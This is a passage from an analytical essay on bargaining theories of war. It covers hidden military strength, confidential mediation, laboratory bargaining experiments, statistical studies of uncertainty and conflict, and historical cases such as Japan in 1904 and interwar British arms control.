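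Bargaining theories usually treat uncertainty as a cause of war, but in Vaynman's account the uncertainty is about a rival's incentive to cheat rather than its strength. Her opening case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the superpowers signed while each had reason to doubt the other. She concedes that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce. Coe and Vaynman attribute the same treaty to a change in how dangerous each side thought inspections were. Both explanations could be true, and we cannot tell from one treaty which mattered more.

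### A third party that keeps secrets

Another way around the trade-off is to have a third party inspect. Coe and Vaynman suggest a monitor that gets full access but tells the leader only whether the trailing state has complied. In principle, this gives the leader the assurance it needs without a military advantage. But the leader may suspect the monitor of covering up violations, and the trailing state may fear that the leader's spies will infiltrate the monitor, as American intelligence reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

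*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how much a mediator can achieve by controlling who learns what, even if it cannot inspect anything or enforce its decisions. Two states dispute a prize. Each is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Each privately reports its strength to the mediator and may lie. The mediator then either proposes a division to both states or quits. The states fight if it quits or if either rejects the proposal.

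Suppose two states are bargaining over 100 dollars, a war would destroy 20 of them, and each state is equally likely to be strong or weak. If two equally strong states fight, each gets 40 dollars. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state gets 64 and the weak state gets 16. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 52 dollars from war, so it will not accept an even split. If the states cannot communicate, the best proposal gives one of them 64 dollars, which it accepts whatever its strength. The other accepts the remaining 36 only if it is weak, so war breaks out half the time.

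Two states can do better by telling each other how strong they are, but a weak state will claim to be strong unless the claim is risky. Talks must therefore often collapse when both states claim to be strong. A mediator faces the same problem but can solve it with less war.

| Reported strengths | Direct talks | Confidential mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 64–36 | 64–36 in 69 percent of cases, otherwise 50–50 |
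| Both strong | War in 82 percent of cases, otherwise 50–50 | War in 57 percent of cases, otherwise 50–50 |
| Overall chance of war | 21 percent | 14 percent |

The mediator's advantage comes from sometimes proposing an even split between a strong state and a weak one. A strong state that receives this proposal cannot tell whether its rival is also strong. Given how often the mediator proposes an even split in each case, there is a 42 percent chance that the rival is weak. Fighting is then worth exactly 50 dollars to the strong state, the same as the split, so it accepts. If it knew that its rival was weak, it would fight, because fighting would be worth 64 dollars.

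A mediator makes it safer for a weak state to tell the truth. In direct talks, admitting weakness to a strong rival always brings 36 dollars. With a mediator it sometimes brings 50, because the rival never learns that the state is weak. A weak state that lied would get more from a weak rival but would risk a war with a strong one, which is worth only 16 dollars to it. The mediator sets the chance of war so that lying brings no more than honesty does, about 45 dollars on average. Because honesty brings more than it does in direct talks, a smaller risk of war is enough to deter lying. Hörner and colleagues proved that even an arbitrator with the power to enforce its decisions could not make war less likely than the mediator does.

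Mediation benefits weak states. In the example, a weak state expects about 45 dollars with the mediator and 43 in direct talks. A strong state expects 52 with the mediator and almost 53 in direct talks, so it would slightly prefer to talk directly.

The mediator must also be willing to quit and let the states fight. When both claim to be strong, it has to do this more than half the time, even though an even split would satisfy them. If it always looked for a settlement, weak states would have no reason to admit weakness, and Hörner and colleagues conclude that mediation may then be no better than direct talks. A mediator that cares about peace will find it hard to keep a promise to quit. Hörner and colleagues report that third parties mediated 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and suggest that the value of confidentiality may be one reason. The figure doesn't show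 whether those mediators behaved as the model requires.

The secrecy is also incomplete, because a state that receives an offer of 64 dollars knows that its rival is weak. A weak state that fears further demands later, as in Sechser's model, therefore gets only partial protection. The advantage also depends on what states hide. Fey and Ramsay found that when states hide their costs of war, private meetings with a mediator offer no benefit over direct talks. A rival's costs do not change what a state would win by fighting, so uncertainty about them does not make the state more willing to settle.

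In the example, a 14 percent chance of war remains because nobody can check the states' reports. A mediator that could verify them would propose a 50–50 split to equally strong states and 64–36 to unequal ones, and every state would accept. To verify the reports, the mediator would need its own inspectors, and both states would have to trust it with everything the inspectors saw.

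## Laboratory experiments on bargaining with hidden strength

In a laboratory, experimenters set each player's strength and what each player knows, and they can change one while keeping everything else the same. Volunteers bargain over small sums and lose part of the money if they fight. Because experimenters know every player's true strength, they can also check whether players judged their rivals correctly, which is rarely possible with governments.

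### A hidden cost of war and a coming shift in power

*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015) combines both of Fearon's routes to war, private information and the commitment problem, in one game. Two volunteers lead rival countries, A and B, and bargain over a prize of 10 points, each worth 50 cents. A proposes a division, and B accepts it or fights. The countries are equally strong at this stage, so a war gives each 5 points minus its cost of war. If B accepts, A grows stronger and confirms its demand, and B again accepts or fights. A war now gives A 7 points and B 3, minus their costs.

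Quek varied whether A's first demand was enforced and whether players knew each other's cost of war. With enforcement, the computer held A to its first demand. Without it, A could ask for more once it was stronger. Some pairs knew both costs. In the others, each player knew only their own cost and that the rival's was equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. Each player played five rounds with enforcement and five without, against a new opponent every round. The instructions in the appendix to *Rationalist Experiments on War* give all players a cost of 2 points. With that cost, players who followed the model would behave as follows.

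| | Both know the costs of war | Each knows only its own cost |
|---|---|---|
| A must keep its first demand | A demands 7 and B accepts | A demands 6 or 7 and believes it is risking war |
| A can raise its demand later | B fights at once | B fights at once |

If both sides know the costs and A can raise its demand, A will eventually ask for 9 points, because by then B can expect only 1 from fighting. B anticipates this, so it ignores A's first proposal and fights immediately for 3. A also gets 3, so both would have done better with a binding division that gave each at least 4.

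Quek found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Hiding the costs of war made no significant difference when power was about to shift.

The second result is weak evidence against private information as a cause of war. Without enforcement, the model predicts certain war even when both players know the costs, so hiding them could not make war more likely. With enforcement, there is still little room for an effect. If A does not know B's cost, it should think that a demand of 6 has a one in five chance of causing war and a demand of 7 a two in five chance. Each demand is worth 5.4 points to A on average, compared with 5 for safely demanding an even split. But a B whose cost is 2 has no reason to refuse either demand, so only a player who demanded 8 or more should have provoked a war. The hidden information also concerned resolve, not capability, since both players always knew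 how much of the prize each would win by fighting.

The effect of the commitment problem probably depends on how much a war costs. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied wars over a power shift in a similar setting and found that high fighting costs almost eliminated them if the rising player's first offer was large enough. In Quek's game, A's opening proposal paid B nothing until the second stage, so A could not reassure B with a generous first offer.

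People also fight when nothing is hidden, although Fearon's model predicts peace in that case. In another bargaining game, both players knew the odds of victory, but about a quarter of the interactions still led to conflict, whether the odds were close or lopsided. Differences between treatments are therefore more informative than the level of conflict in any one treatment.

### What players infer from a rival's choices

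In the signalling models, the likelihood of war depends on what each side infers from the other's behaviour. *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Tingley and Wang, 2010) measured these inferences by paying players to guess.

Ninety-six undergraduates played a game in which one player could challenge another. The other player then resisted or gave way, and a challenger who met resistance either fought or backed down. If the other player gave way, the challenger gained 0.5 points and the other player lost 0.3. A challenger who backed down lost 0.1 points in some sessions and 0.3 in others. Each player had a secret number, zero on average, that raised or lowered that player's payoff from fighting. After each move, players guessed their rival's number and earned more for closer guesses.

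In theory, if the penalty for backing down is only 0.1, everyone should challenge because bluffing risks little, and the other player should learn nothing from a challenge. If the penalty is 0.3, only players with numbers above −0.72 should challenge, and their numbers should average 0.94. After a challenge, players guessed that the challenger's number was 0.77 on average when the penalty was large and 0.58 when it was small, a difference in the predicted direction but smaller than predicted. These guesses were close to the truth, because challengers did not follow the theory exactly either and sometimes declined to challenge even when the penalty was small.

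Players read weakness less accurately.

| Rival's choice | Backing down cheap: true average | Backing down cheap: average guess | Backing down expensive: true average | Backing down expensive: average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Did not challenge | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.87 | −1.44 |
| Resisted | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Gave way | −1.93 | −1.19 | −1.88 | −1.36 |

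In the last three rows, the guesses moved only 62 to 77 percent of the way from zero to the truth. When a rival yielded, about a third of players guessed exactly zero, as if yielding were no evidence. In Sechser's model, a state that yields reveals its weakness and invites further demands. These players only partly drew that conclusion, which would make yielding less harmful than the model predicts.

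But the players had little reason to think hard about these guesses. If nobody challenged, the round was over, and a challenger's decision to fight depended only on the challenger's own number. Only the guess about a challenger mattered for a later move, and it was roughly right. Tingley and Wang note that beliefs followed the theory most closely where players needed them to make a choice. A government needs such beliefs to decide how much to demand from a rival, so it may interpret a concession more accurately than the students did.

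### Choosing to show strength

Economists have tested unravelling, in which silence ends up revealing weakness, more often with sellers and buyers in mind than with rival states. In these experiments, a sender learns a number, such as the quality of a product, and can show it or stay silent but cannot lie. A receiver then guesses the number. Unravelling usually stops partway, because senders with middling numbers stay silent too often and receivers guess too high when senders are silent. Neither letting players consult others nor describing the game in terms of hygiene ratings fixed this. When several senders competed, more of them disclosed, but guesses about silent senders did not improve significantly.

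In the 100-dollar bargain with three equally likely types, generous guesses of this kind would protect weak states. Suppose that only the weakest type stays silent. A leader that understood this would pay a silent rival 20 dollars, while a leader that started from the average of 35 and moved only 70 percent of the way to 20 would pay 24.50. The weakest type would gain 4.50 dollars, and the middle type would have less reason to disclose. The middle type would stay silent if disclosure lowered its chance of winning by more than 10.5 percentage points, down from a threshold of 15.

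A business rival, unlike a buyer, can use disclosed information against the player who revealed it. *Voluntary disclosure under imperfect competition* reports an experiment in which two firms choose how much to produce and one firm's manager can disclose private information about costs. When the information was about industry-wide costs, managers disclosed bad news and withheld good news. This was in their interest, because a competitor that expects high costs produces less and leaves more of the market to the other firm. Competitors adjusted their production accordingly.

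A firm's own cost is more like hidden strength. A low-cost firm has a reason to reveal its advantage, because a competitor that expects it to produce a lot will cut back. But managers disclosed low costs no more readily than high ones, so a competitor that took silence as a sign of high costs would often have been wrong.

*Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, a theoretical paper by Ewerhart and Lareida, suggests that weak players can also gain by revealing themselves. In a contest, both sides spend effort to win a prize and nobody makes an offer, so a weak contestant, unlike a weak bargainer, has no settlement to lose. If one contestant is clearly the favourite, the weakest possible underdog discloses its weakness so that the favourite will relax, and the strongest possible favourite discloses its strength to discourage the underdog. Everyone's strength then becomes known.

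Secrecy about weapons can strengthen deterrence. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment in which players spend money on weapons in every round, and the player with more weapons can pay to strike the other. A strike destroys almost all of the victim's earning potential and its ability to strike back. Deterrence worked better when players could not see each other's stocks. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's argument that doubt can protect a state that has no weapon, although the experiment had no inspectors and no dangerous type of owner. A balance of power also kept the peace. Trade that benefited both sides reduced the risk of confrontation but did not necessarily prevent a costly arms race.

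### Admitting weakness to a mediator

In the model by Hörner and colleagues, a mediator prevents some wars by learning each side's strength in confidence and sometimes concealing it from the other. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila had people play this game in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020). Two players, each secretly strong or weak, divided a sum that shrank if they fought. In one treatment, the players sent each other messages about their strength, or stayed silent, and then made their demands. In the other, they sent the messages to a computer whose rules they knew, and the computer either proposed a division or left them to fight.

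Players were significantly more honest with the computer, especially in admitting that they were weak, but peace was no more frequent. Casella and colleagues found that the most peaceful outcome breaks down if players are even slightly dishonest. In the earlier 100-dollar example, a strong state accepts an even split only because fighting is worth exactly as much to it. If one weak state in twenty falsely claims to be strong, the strong state's rival is slightly more likely to be weak, and fighting becomes worth about 10 cents more than the split. A strong state that cares only about its payoff then refuses the split, and war follows.

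The players refused less often than this calculation implies, but often enough to cancel the mediator's advantage. Peace was also rarer than predicted when the mediator concealed nothing. These mistakes cost individual players little, so they had little reason to correct them. Casella and colleagues knew of only one other experiment on a mediation scheme taken from theory, in which only one side had a secret. There too, players told the truth more often with a mediator, and their payoffs improved moderately. Confidentiality seems to make weak players more candid, but in Casella's game this did not lead to more peace.

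### What students and small sums can show

Quek told each player to act as a national leader and get the best deal for the country, but a war cost the player only one dollar. Tingley and Wang's students earned about 7 dollars on average, plus 10 for turning up. Quek argues that the small stakes matter less than they seem to, because the models depend on the relative size of payoffs, not their absolute size. He also suggests that small stakes may understate the commitment problem, since people who could die because of a broken promise would presumably be even less trusting.

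That argument holds only if war in the experiments costs about as much, relative to the prize, as real war does. In Quek's game, a war costs each side a fifth of the prize. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more than anything in dispute, and the power-shift experiment by Abbink and colleagues suggests that high costs can remove most of the danger that Quek measured.

Hiding information in a bargaining game can change how much fairness matters to players, as well as their estimates of each other. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, studied variations on a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. As they removed information, offers became less generous, and people accepted unfair offers more often. A treatment that hides strength could therefore cause some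 wars through miscalculation and prevent others by making unfairness harder to notice. These effects might cancel out, so that the experimenter sees no difference in how often wars occur.

Fearon's models are meant to describe any rational decision-maker, so Quek considers volunteers a fair test of them, even though the volunteers are not national leaders. Volunteers who behave as a model predicts show that people can respond to its incentives, but departures from the model may reflect inexperience, and governments have advisers and more time. Tingley and Wang suggest that players working in teams might update their beliefs more fully. There is some reason to doubt this, because players who could consult others in the disclosure experiment were just as naive about silence as players who decided alone.

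These experiments also leave out the main reason Slantchev and Lindsey give for hiding strength, which is that a rival who discovers it can prepare a defence. In the games of Quek, Tingley and Wang, and Casella and colleagues, the computer assigns each player's strength or cost of war, and no such defence can change the outcome of a war. The experiments therefore provide evidence about bluffing, silence and honesty, but do not test whether a state would fight to keep a plan secret.

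## Statistical studies of uncertainty about strength and the onset of war

Unlike experimenters, political scientists who study real wars often don't know how strong each side was, and they know even less about how strong its rival believed it to be. Their datasets record publicly observable facts, such as the size of armies, steel production and the dates disputes began. The private information that causes war in bargaining models is missing almost by definition, because facts that were easy to record were seldom secret.

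### Why the last step to war may be unpredictable

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that better data would not fully solve this problem. He noted that uncertainty is not enough to cause war, because many uncertain rivals settle. War breaks out when a state underestimates the least that its rival will accept, and peace holds when it overestimates this. To predict war, a researcher would have to know in advance which mistake a state will make. But if some visible feature predicted the mistake, a rational state would notice it too and change its offer. The remaining causes of war must therefore be specific to each case, which places them in the error term, the part of an outcome that a statistical equation leaves unexplained. Gartzke compared the state to an archer who has allowed for everything that regularly affects an arrow's flight and still can't hit the same spot every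 time.

Gartzke concluded that once researchers have found the states that meet every condition for war, they will predict which ones fight about as well as a coin toss would. He derived this from a version of the 100-dollar bargain in which A and B would each win a war half the time and war costs A 20 dollars. B's cost is secret and equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. Gartzke has A demand the amount that a B with average costs would just accept, so the half of Bs with below-average costs refuse and fight.

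However, A can do better than that demand. If B's cost can be as high as 50 dollars, A would demand 75 under Gartzke's rule and earn 52.50 on average. A demand of 65 would earn 54.50, because fewer rivals would fight. The best demand and the chance of war both depend on how much A doesn't know.

| Highest possible cost of war for B | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65 | 30 percent |
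| 40 | 60 | 25 percent |
| 30 | 55 | 17 percent |
| 20 | 50 | 0 |

The chance of war reaches one half only if war costs A nothing. Gartzke was right that nobody can tell beforehand whether a particular B will fight. But how often such rivals fight depends on A's costs and the range of its uncertainty, both of which researchers may be able to measure roughly.

Gartzke accepted something close to this. He allowed that researchers can use statistics to identify states with no motive or means to fight, and to compare pairs of states that differ systematically in how uncertain they are about each other. Most statistical work on information and war attempts this comparison. He thought his argument was a bigger problem for case studies, because the same conditions can lead to war in one crisis and peace in another. Only a sample with many wars and many peaceful crises can show whether a condition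 makes war more likely.

His argument also assumes that states' beliefs are right on average. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that about 2,000 national security officials were overconfident in tests, in much the same way as the general public. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. If governments share this bias, some wars result from a consistent mistake that researchers could in principle predict. But the tests measured individuals' judgment, and a government in a crisis may correct some of their errors or make them worse.

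### Equal strength as a stand-in for uncertainty

In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) used the visible balance of power as a stand-in for how little states know about each other. He concluded that states know least about each other when they are about equally strong, and that this makes conflict between them more likely. He based this on a model with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and on data on militarized conflict.

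The main weakness of using equal strength as a stand-in for uncertainty is that equal strength could raise the risk of war for other reasons. Power transition theory, one of the two older theories Reed re-examined, also predicts war when a rising state draws level with a leading one. A commitment problem would explain such a war even if each side knew exactly how strong the other was.

It is also unclear whether equally strong rivals are the hardest to judge. Suppose a state's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined forces, and the leading state has 100 units.

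| Rival's visible forces | Rival's hidden forces | Chance of winning the leader sees | True chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (a fifth of the visible forces) | 50 percent | 55 percent |
| 10 | 2 (a fifth of the visible forces) | 9 percent | 11 percent |
| 100 | 10 | 50 percent | 52 percent |
| 10 | 10 | 9 percent | 17 percent |

The leading state makes its largest mistake about an equal if every state hides the same fraction of its strength, but about a weak rival if every state hides the same amount, such as one new weapon. Reed's stand-in therefore works poorly for a trailing state with one important secret.

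Irajpanah (2023), in *Power, Uncertainty, and War Duration*, starts from the opposite expectation to Reed's, that informational theories imply more uncertainty between unequal adversaries. She examined 188 National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments of the American intelligence agencies, using software that scores a text's tone and sorts it by topic. Analysts seemed at least as uncertain about adversaries of similar strength as about unequal ones, which gives Reed's choice some support. But they also found similarly strong adversaries more threatening, and fear may make people sound less certain. The estimates also show only how sure the analysts felt, not how accurate they were.

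### Uncertainty that both sides share

Uncertainty about who would win a war is different from disagreement about who would win. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a study in which the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub estimated how uncertain a war's outcome would be, accounting for other states that might join in. Studies that consider only the two rivals usually link uncertainty with more conflict, but Bas and Schub concluded that greater uncertainty about the outcome makes conflict less likely.

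The bargaining model suggests one reason both results could be true. Two states that agree they are equally likely to win a war can divide what they are disputing evenly, and leaders who dislike gambling will be more willing to settle when the outcome is harder to predict. The danger Blainey described arises when both sides make optimistic guesses about their chances.

Third parties can also cause that kind of disagreement. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* (2018) notes that leaders in a crisis have to guess how other states will respond, and argues that domestic uncertainty can lead rivals to inconsistent estimates and so to war. If a statistical measure combines shared doubt with disagreement, uncertainty could therefore appear to cause war, prevent it or have no effect, depending on the mix of cases.

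States also choose how much to find out, which complicates these studies. In a recent formal model by Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, states can pay to learn privately. The risk of war is highest when learning is moderately expensive, even though cheaper learning creates more private information. Researchers who assume that more private information always means more war could therefore miss its effect, even if private information does cause wars.

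### Measuring what governments believed

Gartzke later worked on a better measure. In *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2021) used public estimates of countries' military capabilities to measure how uncertain outsiders were about them. They asked which features of a state and its strategic environment make its strength hard to assess, but did not test whether this uncertainty leads to war. Public estimates may also differ from what governments learned through their own spies.

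Historical archives give more direct evidence of what leaders believed. Schub's *Are You Certain?* measures certainty in declassified American documents about Cold War crises. It finds that greater certainty about an opponent's military characteristics makes peace more likely only when the evidence justifies that certainty. Schub argues that unjustified certainty is most likely when the officials who run diplomacy have no part in making the estimates and when leaders have no combat experience.

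This largely answers the complaint that the data omit leaders' beliefs, but a disagreement about strength involves two estimates, and one superpower's files supply only one of them. American leaders in the Cold War also had access to far more intelligence than most governments do.

In *Uncertainty and International Conflict*, Alam proposes to infer uncertainty from the pattern of conflicts, because researchers can see whether a conflict began but not whether an information problem was present. Alam's model treats the start of a conflict as the result of two hidden processes, one of which produces information problems, and estimates them separately. Such estimates usually depend heavily on the researcher's assumptions about which observable factors drive each process.

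### Does sharing information reduce conflict?

If private information causes conflict, institutions that help states learn about each other should reduce it. Shannon, Morey and Boehmke, in *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, studied how long disputes lasted between 1950 and 2000. Disputes were shorter when the two states belonged to more of the same international organizations, even after accounting for possible differences between states that get into disputes and those that don't. Organizations designed to ease commitment problems shortened disputes, but those able to reduce differences in information had no effect on their length.

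This is evidence against the informational account, but not strong evidence. It concerns only disputes that had already started. Exchanging information may have prevented others, which a measure of how long disputes last would not include. An organization that can share information may also never receive the most important secrets, since its members decide what to tell it.

What states learn about each other can also encourage them to arm. Kaplow examined nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when more violations had recently occurred. He argues that each member complies only as long as others do, and judges whether they are complying from the regime's record. Better information would therefore reassure or alarm members depending on how good that record was.

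### Which mechanism explains more wars

Gartzke thought commitment problems cause few wars. If a state fights because it fears a rising rival, the war can end only when something removes that fear. If both sides can foresee how the war will end, they can agree on the same terms beforehand. If they can't, uncertainty is again the cause. The remaining possibility is a fight to the finish, which would be so destructive that states would avoid it except in extreme cases.

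This reasoning is incomplete because a victory can destroy the army or industry that made the rival dangerous, while a settlement signed before the war would leave them intact. The peace after the war may therefore depend on a balance of power that no earlier agreement could have created.

Weisiger (2013) thinks commitment problems matter most because of the kind of war they cause. In *Logics of War*, he studied wars between states over the past two centuries, counting a war as long if it lasted more than a year and as intense if soldiers died at a high rate.

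| Kind of war | Examples | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | Falklands, Kosovo | 43 percent | 2 percent |
| Short, high intensity | Russo-Finnish War, Persian Gulf War | 29 percent | 3 percent |
| Long, low intensity | Vietnam, Franco-Turkish War | 18 percent | 9 percent |
| Long, high intensity | World Wars, Iran–Iraq War | 10 percent | 86 percent |

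He argues that a war caused by disagreement about strength limits itself, because fighting settles the disagreement, as Blainey thought, and intense fighting settles it sooner. Wars that leaders start for domestic reasons also tend to stay limited, since the public eventually learns that they are not worth fighting. But a state that fights because it fears decline will usually keep fighting until it has prevented the decline or the decline has happened. The country it attacks may then decide that the attacker will never keep an agreement, and demand unconditional surrender.

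To test this, Weisiger used a stand-in for fear of decline: the change in the two sides' relative power over the ten years before the war, based on an index of military size and spending, population, urban population, iron and steel production, and energy use. If one side was twice as strong as the other ten years before the war and equally strong when it began, the measure is one half. He assumed that leaders expect recent trends to continue, as many Americans expected Japan's economy to keep growing in 1990, just before it stagnated. From these statistics and nine case studies, he concluded that commitment problems produce unusually long and deadly wars.

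Weisiger acknowledged that this stand-in is also imperfect. It scores the Crimean War low because the event Britain feared, Russia taking Constantinople, had not happened. It scores the war between Vietnam and Cambodia high, although he found no clear evidence that either side feared decline. His explanation of short wars also depends on how quickly leaders learn the truth from fighting. In *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), he wrote that theorists still disagree about how much, and how, news from the battlefield leads to settlement.

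More importantly, his sample consists only of wars, so it can show that wars with a large prior shift in power were worse than others, but not how often such shifts ended peacefully. Which mechanism matters more also depends on whether one counts wars or deaths. Short wars make up 72 percent of all wars and 5 percent of the deaths. Disagreement about strength could explain most short wars, though some had domestic causes and a short war may also begin with a commitment problem. The case for commitment problems is much stronger if one counts deaths, which fits Powell's point that long civil wars continue after the fighters know each other well.

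### Testing whether exposed weakness brings larger demands

None of these studies tests whether a state that reveals weakness then faces larger demands. Most measure whether a conflict started or how long it lasted, and the harm from exposure may not appear in either. In the three-type bargain, the weakest type gives up everything without a fight once the leader discovers its strength, and a dataset of disputes would record this as peace. So even solid evidence that openness prevents wars would not show that openness is safe for the weaker state.

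Sechser's study of coercive threats comes closer because it deals with demands, but it examines whether targets gave in, not whether learning of their weakness led challengers to demand more.

A proper test would need a dated list of occasions when one state learned of another's weakness. States that disclose voluntarily are a poor sample because they probably have the least to lose. A better test would compare states whose weakness was exposed against their will, for example by a defector, a captured document or a new kind of satellite, with similar states whose weakness stayed hidden.

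The researcher would also need to know what the stronger state believed before the exposure, perhaps from declassified intelligence estimates like those Irajpanah used. Exposure does little harm to a weak state if its rival already thought it was probably weak. Including such cases in an average would understate the danger to states that others still think may be strong.

Finally, the researcher would have to compare demands for different things, such as a naval base and a trade concession, and look for concessions that weak states made before anyone asked. A state that expects a larger demand may concede early, and a list of threats would omit those concessions.

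## Historical cases: Japan in 1904, Britain between the wars and Iraq after 1991

Archives sometimes show how strong a government thought it was and why it concealed this, which a dataset of wars cannot show. Before attacking Russia in 1904, Japan concealed how well its army could fight. In the early 1930s Britain concealed how weak its forces had become. After 1991 Iraq kept inspectors out of its most sensitive sites, although it had given up the weapons they were looking for.

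Fearon used Japan to illustrate his argument about secrecy. Coe and Vaynman chose their settings because they differed widely in period, arms and states involved, and they studied successful agreements as well as failed ones. Cases chosen for such reasons, rather than at random, can show that leaders have reasoned as a model assumes, but not how often they do. Even if hidden strength caused only five wars in a hundred, a scholar could still find five good examples.

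Coe and Vaynman inferred from their three settings that the transparency–security trade-off explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. Three settings cannot support so broad a claim, especially since they include some of the largest arms races in history. A case tests the theory better when the record could have contradicted it, for example by showing that a state shut inspectors out of places where it had no other secrets.

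### Japan's untested army

In 1903 Japan and Russia exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar made no real concessions. He and his advisers did not want a war in Asia because they thought Russia's resources were better spent elsewhere. But they, like most European observers, were almost certain Russia would win one, and they did not believe Japan would dare to attack. On 4 February 1904 Japan's imperial council decided to go to war. The chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Few of Japan's leaders seem to have been confident, and the navy asked for two more weeks to improve its chances at sea.

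Suppose Russia put its chance of winning at 95 percent, Japan put its own at 50 percent, and war would cost each side 20 of the 100 dollars in dispute. Russia would then value a war at 75 dollars and Japan at 30, so no division could satisfy both. A higher cost of war would have left room for a settlement, but Russia would still have had little reason to propose one. By Russia's estimate, Japan had only a 5 percent chance and would do better to give up all 100 dollars than to fight, so Russia could expect it to back down without any concession.

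Fearon attributes much of this disagreement to what Japan knew and Russia did not. Japan's leaders knew how far a decade of reform, training and investment had improved an army that had seen little fighting. Among the European powers, only Britain, Japan's new ally, had a good idea of this. Japan also had a far better intelligence service, which gave it a clear picture of Russia's strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia. The models usually assume that each state knows its own strength best, so they fit Japan's private information about Russia less well.

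Nearly all historians who have studied the case closely agree that Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. Fearon gives two reasons why Tokyo could not correct the Russian estimate. Russia had no grounds to believe announcements about the quality of Japan's forces, since a weak Japan would have made the same claims. Japan could have been more convincing by explaining how it planned to win, but Russia would then have prepared for that plan, and Japan's chances would have fallen below even.

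The argument about the plan is the stronger of the two. Lindsey points out that soldiers and leaders have often found easy ways to prove what their forces can do. Japan might have been able to let Russian officers watch its troops train without telling them where those troops would land, a possibility that Fearon leaves out. But Russia might then have taken Japan's army more seriously and sent more troops east. Russia was roughly in the position of the opponent in Slantchev's model of feigned weakness, which could prepare effectively but would not make the effort on a faint suspicion.

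There is little evidence, though, that Japan set out to deceive. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who thought Russian contempt for the Japanese army might have come from Japan's deliberate policy of secrecy. Nish traced that policy to long-standing coolness between the two countries, not to a plan for this war. Japan also seems to have wanted Russia to accept its offers, whereas Slantchev's strong state asks for little partly because it hopes for a refusal.

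The chief of staff's estimate depended on attacking at once, which suggests a second problem. Fearon showed separately that an advantage to striking first can shrink the bargaining range even if neither side has secrets, because neither can promise not to use that advantage. Suppose the two countries are dividing 100 dollars and war would cost each of them 20. Japan would win half the time if it struck first, 35 percent of the time if both attacked together, and 20 percent of the time if Russia struck first. Japan would then need at least 30 dollars not to attack. Russia could expect 60 dollars from striking first, so it would leave Japan at most 40. Any settlement would have to give Japan between 30 and 40 dollars. If striking first brought no advantage, the range would be 15 to 55 dollars.

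Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement, but they narrow the range of possible settlements, making miscalculation more dangerous. In 1904 the two problems reinforced each other because the secrecy that protected Japan's first strike also left Russia unaware of how much it needed to concede.

Some of Russia's confidence may have been prejudice. Nish wrote that many Russians held a "derisory" view of the Japanese military. By Fearon's definition, a state whose estimate is distorted by contempt is not fully rational. In Fey and Ramsay's dice game, a rival's willingness to fight is a warning that it may be strong. Russia's mistake shows a limit to this reasoning, because Russia expected Japan to back down and saw no such willingness until Japan attacked. Japan won the war, which fits its own estimate better than Russia's, but one victory cannot show that the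 odds had been even.

### Britain's bare cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers tried to limit their navies, armies and air forces by treaty, but succeeded only with large warships. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what each government could see without inspectors.

| | Large warships | Aircraft | Armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see | Hulls that stood in open shipyards for years | Aircraft in service, but not reserves or how fast factories could expand | Existing units, but not how fast a state could call up trained men |
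| Resemblance to civilian life | Easy to tell from civilian ships | Commercial aircraft and their factories could switch to military use | Former conscripts held civilian jobs |
| Could states verify limits without inspections? | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Limits agreed at Washington and London | No agreement | No agreement |

The British Admiralty judged that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or measuring their guns. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but not a large one. American and French officials agreed that nobody could build a battleship in secret. The strength of air forces and armies was harder to verify. British officials noted, for example, that conscription gave France a supply of skilled mechanics whom its air force could call up in an emergency without paying to train them in peacetime.

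France therefore insisted on inspections in any agreement on land or air forces, since it had no other way to be sure that Germany remained weaker. It had some reason to think inspections would work. The Allies had closely supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and even France, which was inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that the supervision had been effective. Britain agreed, and worried about what it would fail to detect as the supervisors withdrew in the 1920s.

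But Britain would not accept the same treatment itself. In 1932 the Admiralty told the Cabinet that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". It argued that Britain could run this risk only as long as other countries did not know about it. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". In the Treaty of Locarno, Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack. British ministers feared that if inspectors showed France how little Britain had to send, France would consider the guarantee worthless.

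This closely resembles the weakest type in the three-type bargain, which gains from secrecy as long as others think it may well be stronger. It fits Coe and Vaynman's model less well. In that model, a state refuses inspectors because the monitor could use what they learn against it, whereas Britain's main recorded fear was of losing the confidence of a friendly state, and with it a guarantee that helped to restrain Germany. The American position fits the model better, because officials in Washington worried that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines from inspections.

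Refusing inspections did not expose Britain's weakness, although the unravelling argument suggests it should have. This was probably because other states had different reasons for refusing. The United States opposed inspections to protect its defences, not to hide empty stores, so France could not safely treat a refusal as an admission of weakness.

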